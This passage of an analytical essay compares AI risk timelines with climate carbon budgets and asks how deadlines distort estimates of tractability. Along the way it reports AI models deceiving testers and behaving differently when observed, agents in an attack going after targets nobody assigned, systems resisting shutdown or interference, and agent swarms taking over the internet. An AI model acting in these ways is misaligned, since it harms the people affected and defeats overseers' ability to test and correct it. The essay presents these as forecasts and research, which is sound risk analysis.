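| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Governments should agree on red lines | Agreed limits, with a chosen date | End of 2026 |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Lawmakers have about a year to act | Decision window | About September 2027 |
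| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Threshold | March to September 2027 |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Governments should develop a framework within a year | Agreed rules, with a chosen date | November 2027 |

AI has no physical threshold like an ice sheet's. The nearest equivalent is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which AI systems can do something new and dangerous, such as resist being shut down. Amodei's claim is about such a threshold. Hinton's is about how long people have to prepare for one, and he named no event that would show in September 2027 whether he was right. The dates for the red lines and the framework are targets that people set for themselves. If governments miss them, they can still sign an agreement the following year, though they may have lost time they needed.

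Journalists have already blurred these claims, much as they did with the "12 years". In November Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said he saw a high risk of people losing control of AI within three years, and a risk too large to ignore within 6 to 12 months. Hinton found this view worrying, and recalled that he had said AI might surpass human intelligence within ten years. The headline of NTV's Turkish news report, *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), presented Christiano's three years as a new warning from the "father of AI", Hinton's nickname.

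People use short deadlines to call for faster adoption of AI as well as for safeguards. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special representative for industrial AI, said Europe had 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI or fall behind the United States and China, according to UNN's *EU official sounds the alarm over Europe falling behind in AI*. A politician who believed both Snabe and Hinton would have about a year to put safeguards on AI and not much longer to spread it through European industry. The two aims are compatible, but they compete for the same officials and money.

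### How the forecasts have moved

Expected dates for very capable AI have mostly moved closer. Hinton told reporters that predictions for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had shortened from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and then to only a few. Surveys show the same trend. Researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

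Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and in January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that they expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their estimates for automated programming about a year and a half earlier, which put Kokotajlo close to his original forecast.

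Within about a year, the forecasts moved later and then earlier again by about a year and a half, which suggests that nobody should plan around the exact date. The forecasters revised their estimates in public when the evidence changed, as climate scientists do with the carbon budget, so the changes don't show carelessness. But a carbon budget comes from a well-understood calculation, while the AI forecasts depend on judgements about what AI still lacks.

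In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Fortune (2026) commented that he had been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less so about their effects. In March 2025, for example, he said that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but six months later the share at most software companies was far lower. This matters for deadlines because a forecast of when AI will be *able* to do something dangerous can be right even if the harm comes years later or never.

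### Whether anything runs down like a budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and others, says that people took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI, decades could be too long. In May 2023, Hinton told Reuters that it is easy to say what to do about climate change, because things will eventually be all right if people stop burning carbon, but that it was not at all clear what people should do about AI.

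A carbon budget needs a quantity that people can add up, a stable rate at which that quantity causes warming, and a limit. For AI, the nearest candidate for the quantity is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests advanced AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI system attempt the same tasks. The AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

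*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

The trend then seemed to speed up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute, which used an 80 per cent success rate, put it at about four months. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

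The next table shows how much the doubling time affects the date at which the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested that model, so reaching 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2028 |

The three dates span a year, and all start from a figure that METR gave only as a minimum. The estimate of human-induced warming is uncertain by a few tenths of a degree, but temperature measurements don't become less reliable when warming reaches 1.4°C. METR's measure, by contrast, became unreliable just as AI systems reached the task lengths that matter most for the forecasts.

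Better tasks could fix that, but the other two parts of a budget would still be missing. Nobody has chosen a horizon that AI must not exceed. A month is a round number, and using a year of work instead moves the table's first date to late 2027 and its last to the end of 2029. AI risk also has no equivalent of TCRE, the fairly stable figure for how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes. Doubling the horizon may double the danger, hardly change it or multiply it by a hundred, depending on what the longer tasks are and what safeguards people have built. The horizon is a useful sign that AI is improving quickly, but we can't use it to calculate a remaining budget.

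### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also set numerical thresholds for the computing power used to train AI models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked.

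Like 1.5°C, these are agreed limits set at round numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so OpenAI had passed the European limit in 2023, before the law existed. Nothing abrupt happened when it did. The limits also work differently from a carbon budget. A company that exceeds a limit can continue, but must take extra steps, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Operations are counted separately for each model, whereas all CO2 emissions add to the same total.

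The relation between computing power and danger also changes over time. Epoch estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover all the models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Similarly, if the warming caused by a tonne of CO2 tripled every year, any carbon budget would soon be out of date.

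Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore recommended using computing power only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. It suits that purpose because regulators can estimate it before a company trains the model. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to be much use. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change its threshold.

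### The evidence for a threshold

The best candidate for an AI tipping point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Amodei says this is starting to happen across the industry and that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. As with melting ice, the feedback causes runaway change only if it is strong enough.

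In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how many times AI software gets twice as good when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. Each doubling of software quality then comes faster than the one before if their number is above 1, and slower if it is below 1. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple version of the model with a fixed supply of chips, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the last at 1.2, but almost three times as long at 0.4.

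The range includes 1, so nobody knows whether this threshold exists, let alone when AI will cross it. The Amazon rainforest is similarly uncertain, since some models show dieback and most don't. Researchers can check ice sheet models against evidence from warm periods hundreds of thousands of years ago, but they have no earlier case against which to check models of AI automating its own development.

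The level of danger also depends on how careful people are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The same level of capability could then be safe at one company and catastrophic at another. Climate thresholds can also depend on what people do, since overfishing lowers the heat that a reef can withstand, but for AI, people's conduct may determine most of the danger.

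An AI model that behaves well only during tests could make a threshold look further away than it is, a difficulty climate scientists don't face. dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* reports that Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told a meeting in Geneva that tests had shown advanced models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them. An ice sheet can be close to its tipping point without anyone noticing, but observing it doesn't change how fast it melts.

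Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares developing AI to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) repeats the comparison but now thinks Amodei's proposal is closer to slowing to 85.

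If the driver keeps going in the same direction, slowing down only delays the fall, just as emitting the same total of CO2 more slowly only delays the warming. But slowing down does help if the driver can use the time to find the edge, as Amodei hopes. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Häggström's argument is strong against a slowdown in which nobody learns anything, so he and Amodei disagree mostly about how much researchers can learn in the extra time.

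### Whether people can slow the clock

Countries will stop using up the carbon budget when they reach net zero CO2 emissions, and most of what they need to do that already exists. AI progress depends on at least two things, computing power and algorithms, and computing power is easier to slow. Big data centres are hard to hide because they need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Algorithms are harder to slow because new ideas can spread in a paper or a conversation.

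By a rough calculation, a limit on computing power might delay dangerous AI by several years. Epoch estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. With algorithms also becoming three times as efficient each year, the combined improvement is about 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year. Suppose that dangerous AI is five years away at that pace. If governments stopped training runs from getting any bigger, better algorithms alone would take nearly 12 years to produce the same improvement, so the limit would add almost seven years.

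If AI systems doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, dangerous AI would be three and a half years away without a limit and just under six with one, so the delay from the limit would shrink to less than two and a half years. Both results assume that researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more computing power for experiments, so they probably underestimate the delay. But they suggest that a limit would delay dangerous AI the most if governments imposed it before AI takes over much of the research.

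The steps companies have taken so far are much smaller and have hardly slowed development. In November Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström supposes that it takes six more generations of models to reach the critical level. Even if each waiting period delayed everything by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. It would take 26 waiting periods to gain the first of Amodei's extra years. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, and the laws with speed limits proposed in the same essay could achieve more.

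Politicians would have to go much further for that to change. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but that Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese leaders saw one as an attempt to hold China back. The United States and China have since set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow anything down. Amodei himself thinks a complete pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this seems to be an objection only to a one-sided pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

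The climate and AI deadlines also differ in when a delay helps most. For CO2 the timing hardly matters, but Amodei thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have used an extra year in 2023 too, since they have been slow to write laws and are now rushing to do so. Amodei acknowledges that legislation takes time, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

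Reversing AI development is harder than slowing it. People can remove CO2 from the air, though slowly and expensively. They can also shut down a data centre, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or make researchers forget a method they have read about.

### What would be left to do after the date

People who disagree about AI deadlines often disagree about what would happen after the deadline passes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers train an AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals that nobody chose or can find by inspecting it. In their view, a system much more capable than people would pursue those goals and stop anyone from interfering. Engineers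 normally learn from failures, but they couldn't in this case because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI has a sharp threshold that climate change lacks at 1.5°C. Almost all the harm would follow from building superintelligent AI, and after that it would be too late to recover. The threshold depends on someone building the system rather than on a date, so a treaty that stopped everyone could postpone the disaster indefinitely. They say the outcome is easier to predict than the timing, and they would ban anyone from keeping more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. Other researchers dispute several steps in the argument, especially the claims that goals learned in training would be so far from what people want and that no weaker system would give a clear enough warning first.

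Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower disaster in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI does more of these things, these institutions have less reason to look after human interests. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens, and companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the state. Even if no AI rebelled, people could gradually lose influence through choices that each seemed sensible, until they had too little left to reverse the process.

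This would be more like the loss of an ice sheet. The chance to act would pass without any identifiable event, perhaps decades before the worst effects. Any single deadline would be misleading, because action would get harder every year instead of becoming impossible on one day. Waiting for a clear warning would also be a mistake. The weak point in the argument is the claim that people couldn't recover the influence they lost. They have done so before, for instance by winning the vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier movements could threaten to withhold labour or revolt, and that those threats lose their force when AI can do the work and the policing.

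Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect neither kind of disaster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons, and they expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and ordinary security measures. If they are right, society would have many chances to correct mistakes, and a claim that only a year remains could do harm by pushing governments into drastic measures such as restricting who may develop AI.

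But slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't protect anyone from what happens inside an AI company, where the developers are also the first users. If AI speeds up AI research, the most dangerous systems could appear before most of the economy has adopted the current ones. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they don't mean harmless or predictable. In November 2025 they published an essay with Kokotajlo and two other *AI 2027* authors. Both sides accepted that AI would stay a normal technology until it became far more general and capable, and that it would stop being one if such a system arrived and spread within the next decade. They also agreed that a secret explosion of AI progress would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

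The Hugging Face attack fits parts of each side's view. Agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, the kind of behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares warn about in far more capable systems. But no one was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and people could investigate what had gone wrong and tighten their safeguards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Amodei warns that in the next 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could do damage that would be harder to contain.

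## What a deadline does to an estimate of tractability

Someone who believes that lawmakers have about a year to act on AI still has to decide which work to fund. People who compare global problems usually ask how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do. The answer depends partly on tractability, the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that gives career advice, made this precise. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the value of an extra dollar into three parts:

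good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

80,000 Hours scores problems on scale, neglectedness and tractability, which it calls solvability. To score solvability, it asks what fraction of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled the effort aimed directly at it. A problem scores 8 points if the answer is 100 per cent, 6 points for 10 per cent and 4 points for 1 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.

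The formula contains no dates, so a deadline can affect the result only by changing how the problem is defined. A programme that avoids some warming solves part of the problem, whenever it finishes, if the problem is the harm from global warming, but it may solve none of it if the problem is how to keep warming below 1.5°C. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently, for example as malaria rather than global health as a whole. Adding a date to the definition can make an even bigger difference.

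### The assumption of smooth returns

Estimates of tractability usually assume that each doubling of resources does about as much good as the last, so benefits rise with the logarithm of spending. Suppose the world spends $100 million on a problem, and doubling this would solve 10 per cent of it. The first extra million would then solve about 0.14 per cent of the problem, and the hundredth about half as much.

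Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed why this can be reasonable even for a problem with no partial solutions. He imagined a problem that stays completely unsolved until people have spent an amount D, and is then completely solved. Often nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. If D is equally likely to be anywhere between x and y on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

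log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

If D could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of spending within that range adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Uncertainty about D smooths out the threshold, as it does for a tipping point at an unknown temperature.

Whole fields of research often show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that spending on drug research has grown exponentially, while the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate. He expects the pattern to fail at the very beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when they may be lower. It also fails if people already know a slow but reliable method, because success then becomes very likely once they have the resources to use it.

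A deadline can reduce the chance of solving a problem without making the problem less tractable. Cotton-Barratt measures tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is what people have spent so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For nuclear fusion he guessed a 50 per cent chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times the total so far, which gives 0.5 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.11. Suppose a deadline leaves time to reach only ten times that total. Ten is halfway to a hundred on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success falls to 25 per cent, but 0.25 ÷ ln 10 is also about 0.11. Each doubling of spending before the deadline still adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. A funder who hears that people will probably miss a deadline shouldn't conclude from this alone that extra work would achieve little.

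### Ten billion tonnes of CO2

A programme that avoids 10 billion tonnes of CO2 prevents 0.0045°C of warming, at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, whether it does so before or after people use up the carbon budget for 1.5°C. If damage grows with the square of warming, the programme prevents slightly more damage if it comes after that point.

The result is very different if the aim is to put off the deadline. The June 2026 budget of Forster and colleagues lasts until about the start of February 2029 at 42 billion tonnes a year. Avoiding 10 billion tonnes adds 10 ÷ 42 of a year, or nearly three months, and moves the date to early May. (Measured by when warming reaches 1.5°C, the delay is only two months, because 0.0045°C is about a sixth of a year's warming at the recent rate.)

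If only staying below the limit counts, even these months are worthless. UNEP already considers overshoot unavoidable, and 10 billion tonnes won't change that.

| How people judge the programme | If it finishes before the budget runs out | If it starts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| By warming avoided | 0.0045°C | 0.0045°C |
| By delay to the deadline | nearly three months | nothing |
| By whether warming stays below 1.5°C | nothing | nothing |

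To estimate tractability, suppose that the programme adds 1 per cent to the world's spending on cutting emissions. Current policies would lead to about 1.4°C of further warming by the end of the century, so the programme solves about 0.3 per cent of the problem (0.0045 ÷ 1.4). Doubling spending takes about 70 successive increases of 1 per cent. If returns are logarithmic, each increase does the same amount of good, so doubling would solve about a fifth of the problem, which is worth between 6 and 7 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. If the problem is instead keeping warming below 1.5°C, the same programme solves none of it.

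Choosing a new limit makes the programme look useful again. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, puts the remaining budget for 1.7°C at 510 billion tonnes of CO2, or about 12 years at 2026 emissions. A programme that could no longer delay 1.5°C now delays 1.7°C by nearly three months, though it avoids the same amount of CO2.

### How the date distorts the estimate

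A single deadline gives a programme either full credit or none. With the 2029 date, a programme that finishes in January counts as on time and one that finishes in March counts as late, even though nobody knows the date that precisely. If emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, they will total about 250 billion tonnes between January 2026 and January 2032. Forster and colleagues' figures imply that stopping emissions then would still leave a 17 to 33 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C, counting only the uncertainty in how strongly the climate responds to CO2. An estimate based on 2029 alone would put that chance at zero.

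A fixed date also makes slow work look worthless. A new way of making cement that saved 1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 30 years, starting in 2032, would avoid 30 billion tonnes. That is three times as much as the programme above, but it would not delay a 2029 deadline. A funder who cared only about that deadline would choose the smaller programme.

Once the date has passed, every programme scores zero, so the estimate can't help anyone choose between avoiding 10 billion tonnes and avoiding 100 billion. The evidence that deadlines make the public fatalistic is mixed, but even an analyst who felt no despair would conclude from the same definition that further effort was pointless.

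Finally, people can move the date without reducing the harm. A government could postpone 10 billion tonnes of emissions from 2027 to 2035 and delay the crossing by as much as if it had avoided them. But the planet would end up just as warm as it would have without the postponement, because total emissions would be the same. If officials reported only the new crossing date, postponing and avoiding the emissions would look equally successful.

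### What a deadline gets right

An estimate per doubling doesn't show how long the work takes, which sometimes matters more than anything else. If nobody solves a research problem this year, someone will usually solve it later, and people lose the benefit they would have had in the meantime. Cotton-Barratt gives the exception of a cypher that someone needs to break to read one message. Breaking it is worth nothing once the message stops mattering, so the estimate should take that date into account.

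Deadlines also help people put tasks in the right order. Suppose a government wants inspectors to start testing AI models in four years. Designing the tests will take three years and training the inspectors will take one, so work on the tests has to begin almost at once, while the training can wait. A list ranked only by tractability might put the training first because it is easier, and the inspectors would then be ready years before the tests were.

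Working back from a date can also show that a plan is too slow. By UNEP's figures, tree planting takes about a century to lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree, so a plan to start planting in 2045 can't do much about a mid-century peak in warming, however cheap the trees are. The trees could still help bring the temperature down later.

### A hypothetical AI safety programme

The numbers in this example are invented. A safety programme starts now and takes four years to mature. If it is ready when dangerous AI arrives, it prevents a tenth of the harm, and so solves 10 per cent of the problem.

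One funder assumes that dangerous AI will arrive in exactly three years. Another gives it a 30 per cent chance of arriving in two years, 30 per cent in three, 20 per cent in six and 20 per cent in ten. Both have a median forecast of three years.

The result also depends on how much harm a late programme can still prevent. In the irreversible case, the arrival of dangerous AI determines the whole outcome, so a late programme prevents nothing. In the gradual case, the harm is spread evenly over the 20 years after arrival, and the programme prevents a tenth of the harm in each year after it matures. If AI arrives after three years, the programme misses one of the 20 years and solves 9.5 per cent of the problem instead of 10.

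| Dangerous AI arrives after | Chance | Share solved, irreversible harm | Share solved, gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 0% | 9% |
| 3 years | 30% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 6 years | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Average over the spread** | | **4%** | **9.55%** |
| **Fixed date of 3 years** | | **0%** | **9.5%** |

For irreversible harm, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 per cent. For gradual harm, it is 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.55 per cent.

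The assumption about irreversibility makes the biggest difference. With the fixed date, changing that assumption moves the result from 0 to 9.5 per cent. Replacing the fixed date with a spread adds 4 percentage points if the harm is irreversible, but almost nothing if it is gradual. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the first serious failure would kill everyone therefore has much more reason to care about dates than someone who expects society to have many chances to correct its mistakes, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

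Gradual harm doesn't always make lateness a minor problem, though. If all the harm occurred within two years of arrival rather than 20, the average over the spread would fall to 5.5 per cent. And if people steadily lost the power to correct mistakes, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a late programme might work less well. If it worked half as well, the average in the 20-year case would fall to about 6.8 per cent.

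A fixed date can also make a programme look too good. Suppose the funder with the fixed date moved it from three years to four and a half and then back, much as the *AI 2027* forecasters did with theirs. Its estimate of how much of an irreversible problem the programme would solve would rise from nothing to the full 10 per cent, then fall back to nothing. If the funder with a spread of dates moved every date a year and a half later, its estimate would rise from 4 to 7 per cent.

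### Which spread to use

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for so long, he thinks, that nobody can reasonably be confident of a narrow range of years. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that July, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, but he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. To someone who looks only at the median, a four-year programme seems certain to finish in time. The interview's summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists relying on single estimates and ignoring their error bars among common mistakes.

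Some periods may also matter more than their probability suggests. *Timelines to what* reports how much weight the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives to different periods when deciding what to do: 15 per cent to the years before 2029, 25 per cent to 2029–2032, 20 per cent to 2033–2036 and 40 per cent to later years. These weights favour later years more than his forecasts do. If the hypothetical programme matured in January 2031, halfway through the second period, it would be ready for 12.5 + 20 + 40 = 72.5 per cent of the weight. In the irreversible case, it would solve 7.25 per cent of the problem instead of 4 per cent.

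Unfinished work can have some value too. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete line of safety research could guide AI-assisted researchers, who might otherwise have to rely more on an AI's judgement about what to study. If three years of work on the hypothetical programme were worth half as much as four, the estimate under the fixed date would be 5 per cent instead of zero. The argument depends on AI becoming useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous, and on people being able to trust its help.

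### Why an early date can make work more valuable

If dangerous AI comes soon, people will have less time to work on making it safe. With logarithmic returns, the benefit of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need a solution. An earlier date makes r smaller and so makes each unit more valuable, an effect that belongs under neglectedness rather than tractability.

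Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He used the median estimates of a few colleagues. They thought early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but they expected the late problem to receive 10 times as much work in total, and thought work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early one. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 10 × 1.5 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the late scenario.

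That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, adding 1 per cent to all the work done so far keeps the total 1 per cent higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done, which his colleagues estimated was three times as much for the late problem. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours work on the late problem. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and warned that his results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. His method is more useful today than his numbers, because the estimates are more than ten years old and people now take early dates much more seriously.

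Some people go further and argue that work for early dates should come first because everything else can wait. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* replies that some work for later dates becomes harder or less effective if delayed. Building a strong AI safety community in China, for example, would probably take a long time. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. A funder who thinks a wide range of dates is plausible can pay for both kinds of work, and the case for each depends on how much value it would lose if delayed.

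### Questions to ask about a deadline

Before using a deadline in an estimate of tractability, it helps to ask:

- What happens on the date? If it only marks the crossing of an agreed limit, work done afterwards may be worth as much as before.
- How much of the harm could people still prevent afterwards? Late work can help with that part, so a programme shouldn't score zero unless the answer is none.
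- How likely is the date to fall after the work is finished? A median doesn't answer this. A programme that takes four years needs the chance that the date is more than four years away.
- What would a half-finished or late programme be worth?
- Would meeting the deadline reduce the total harm, or only postpone it? A delay is useful in itself only if people suffer less in the meantime or use the extra time to prepare.
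- Has the estimate already counted the urgency somewhere else? If an early date raises the value of work because few people will have time to do it, that belongs under neglectedness and shouldn't also raise tractability.
- What would the estimate recommend on the day after the deadline? If it rates every possible programme at zero while people could still prevent serious harm, the definition of the problem is wrong.
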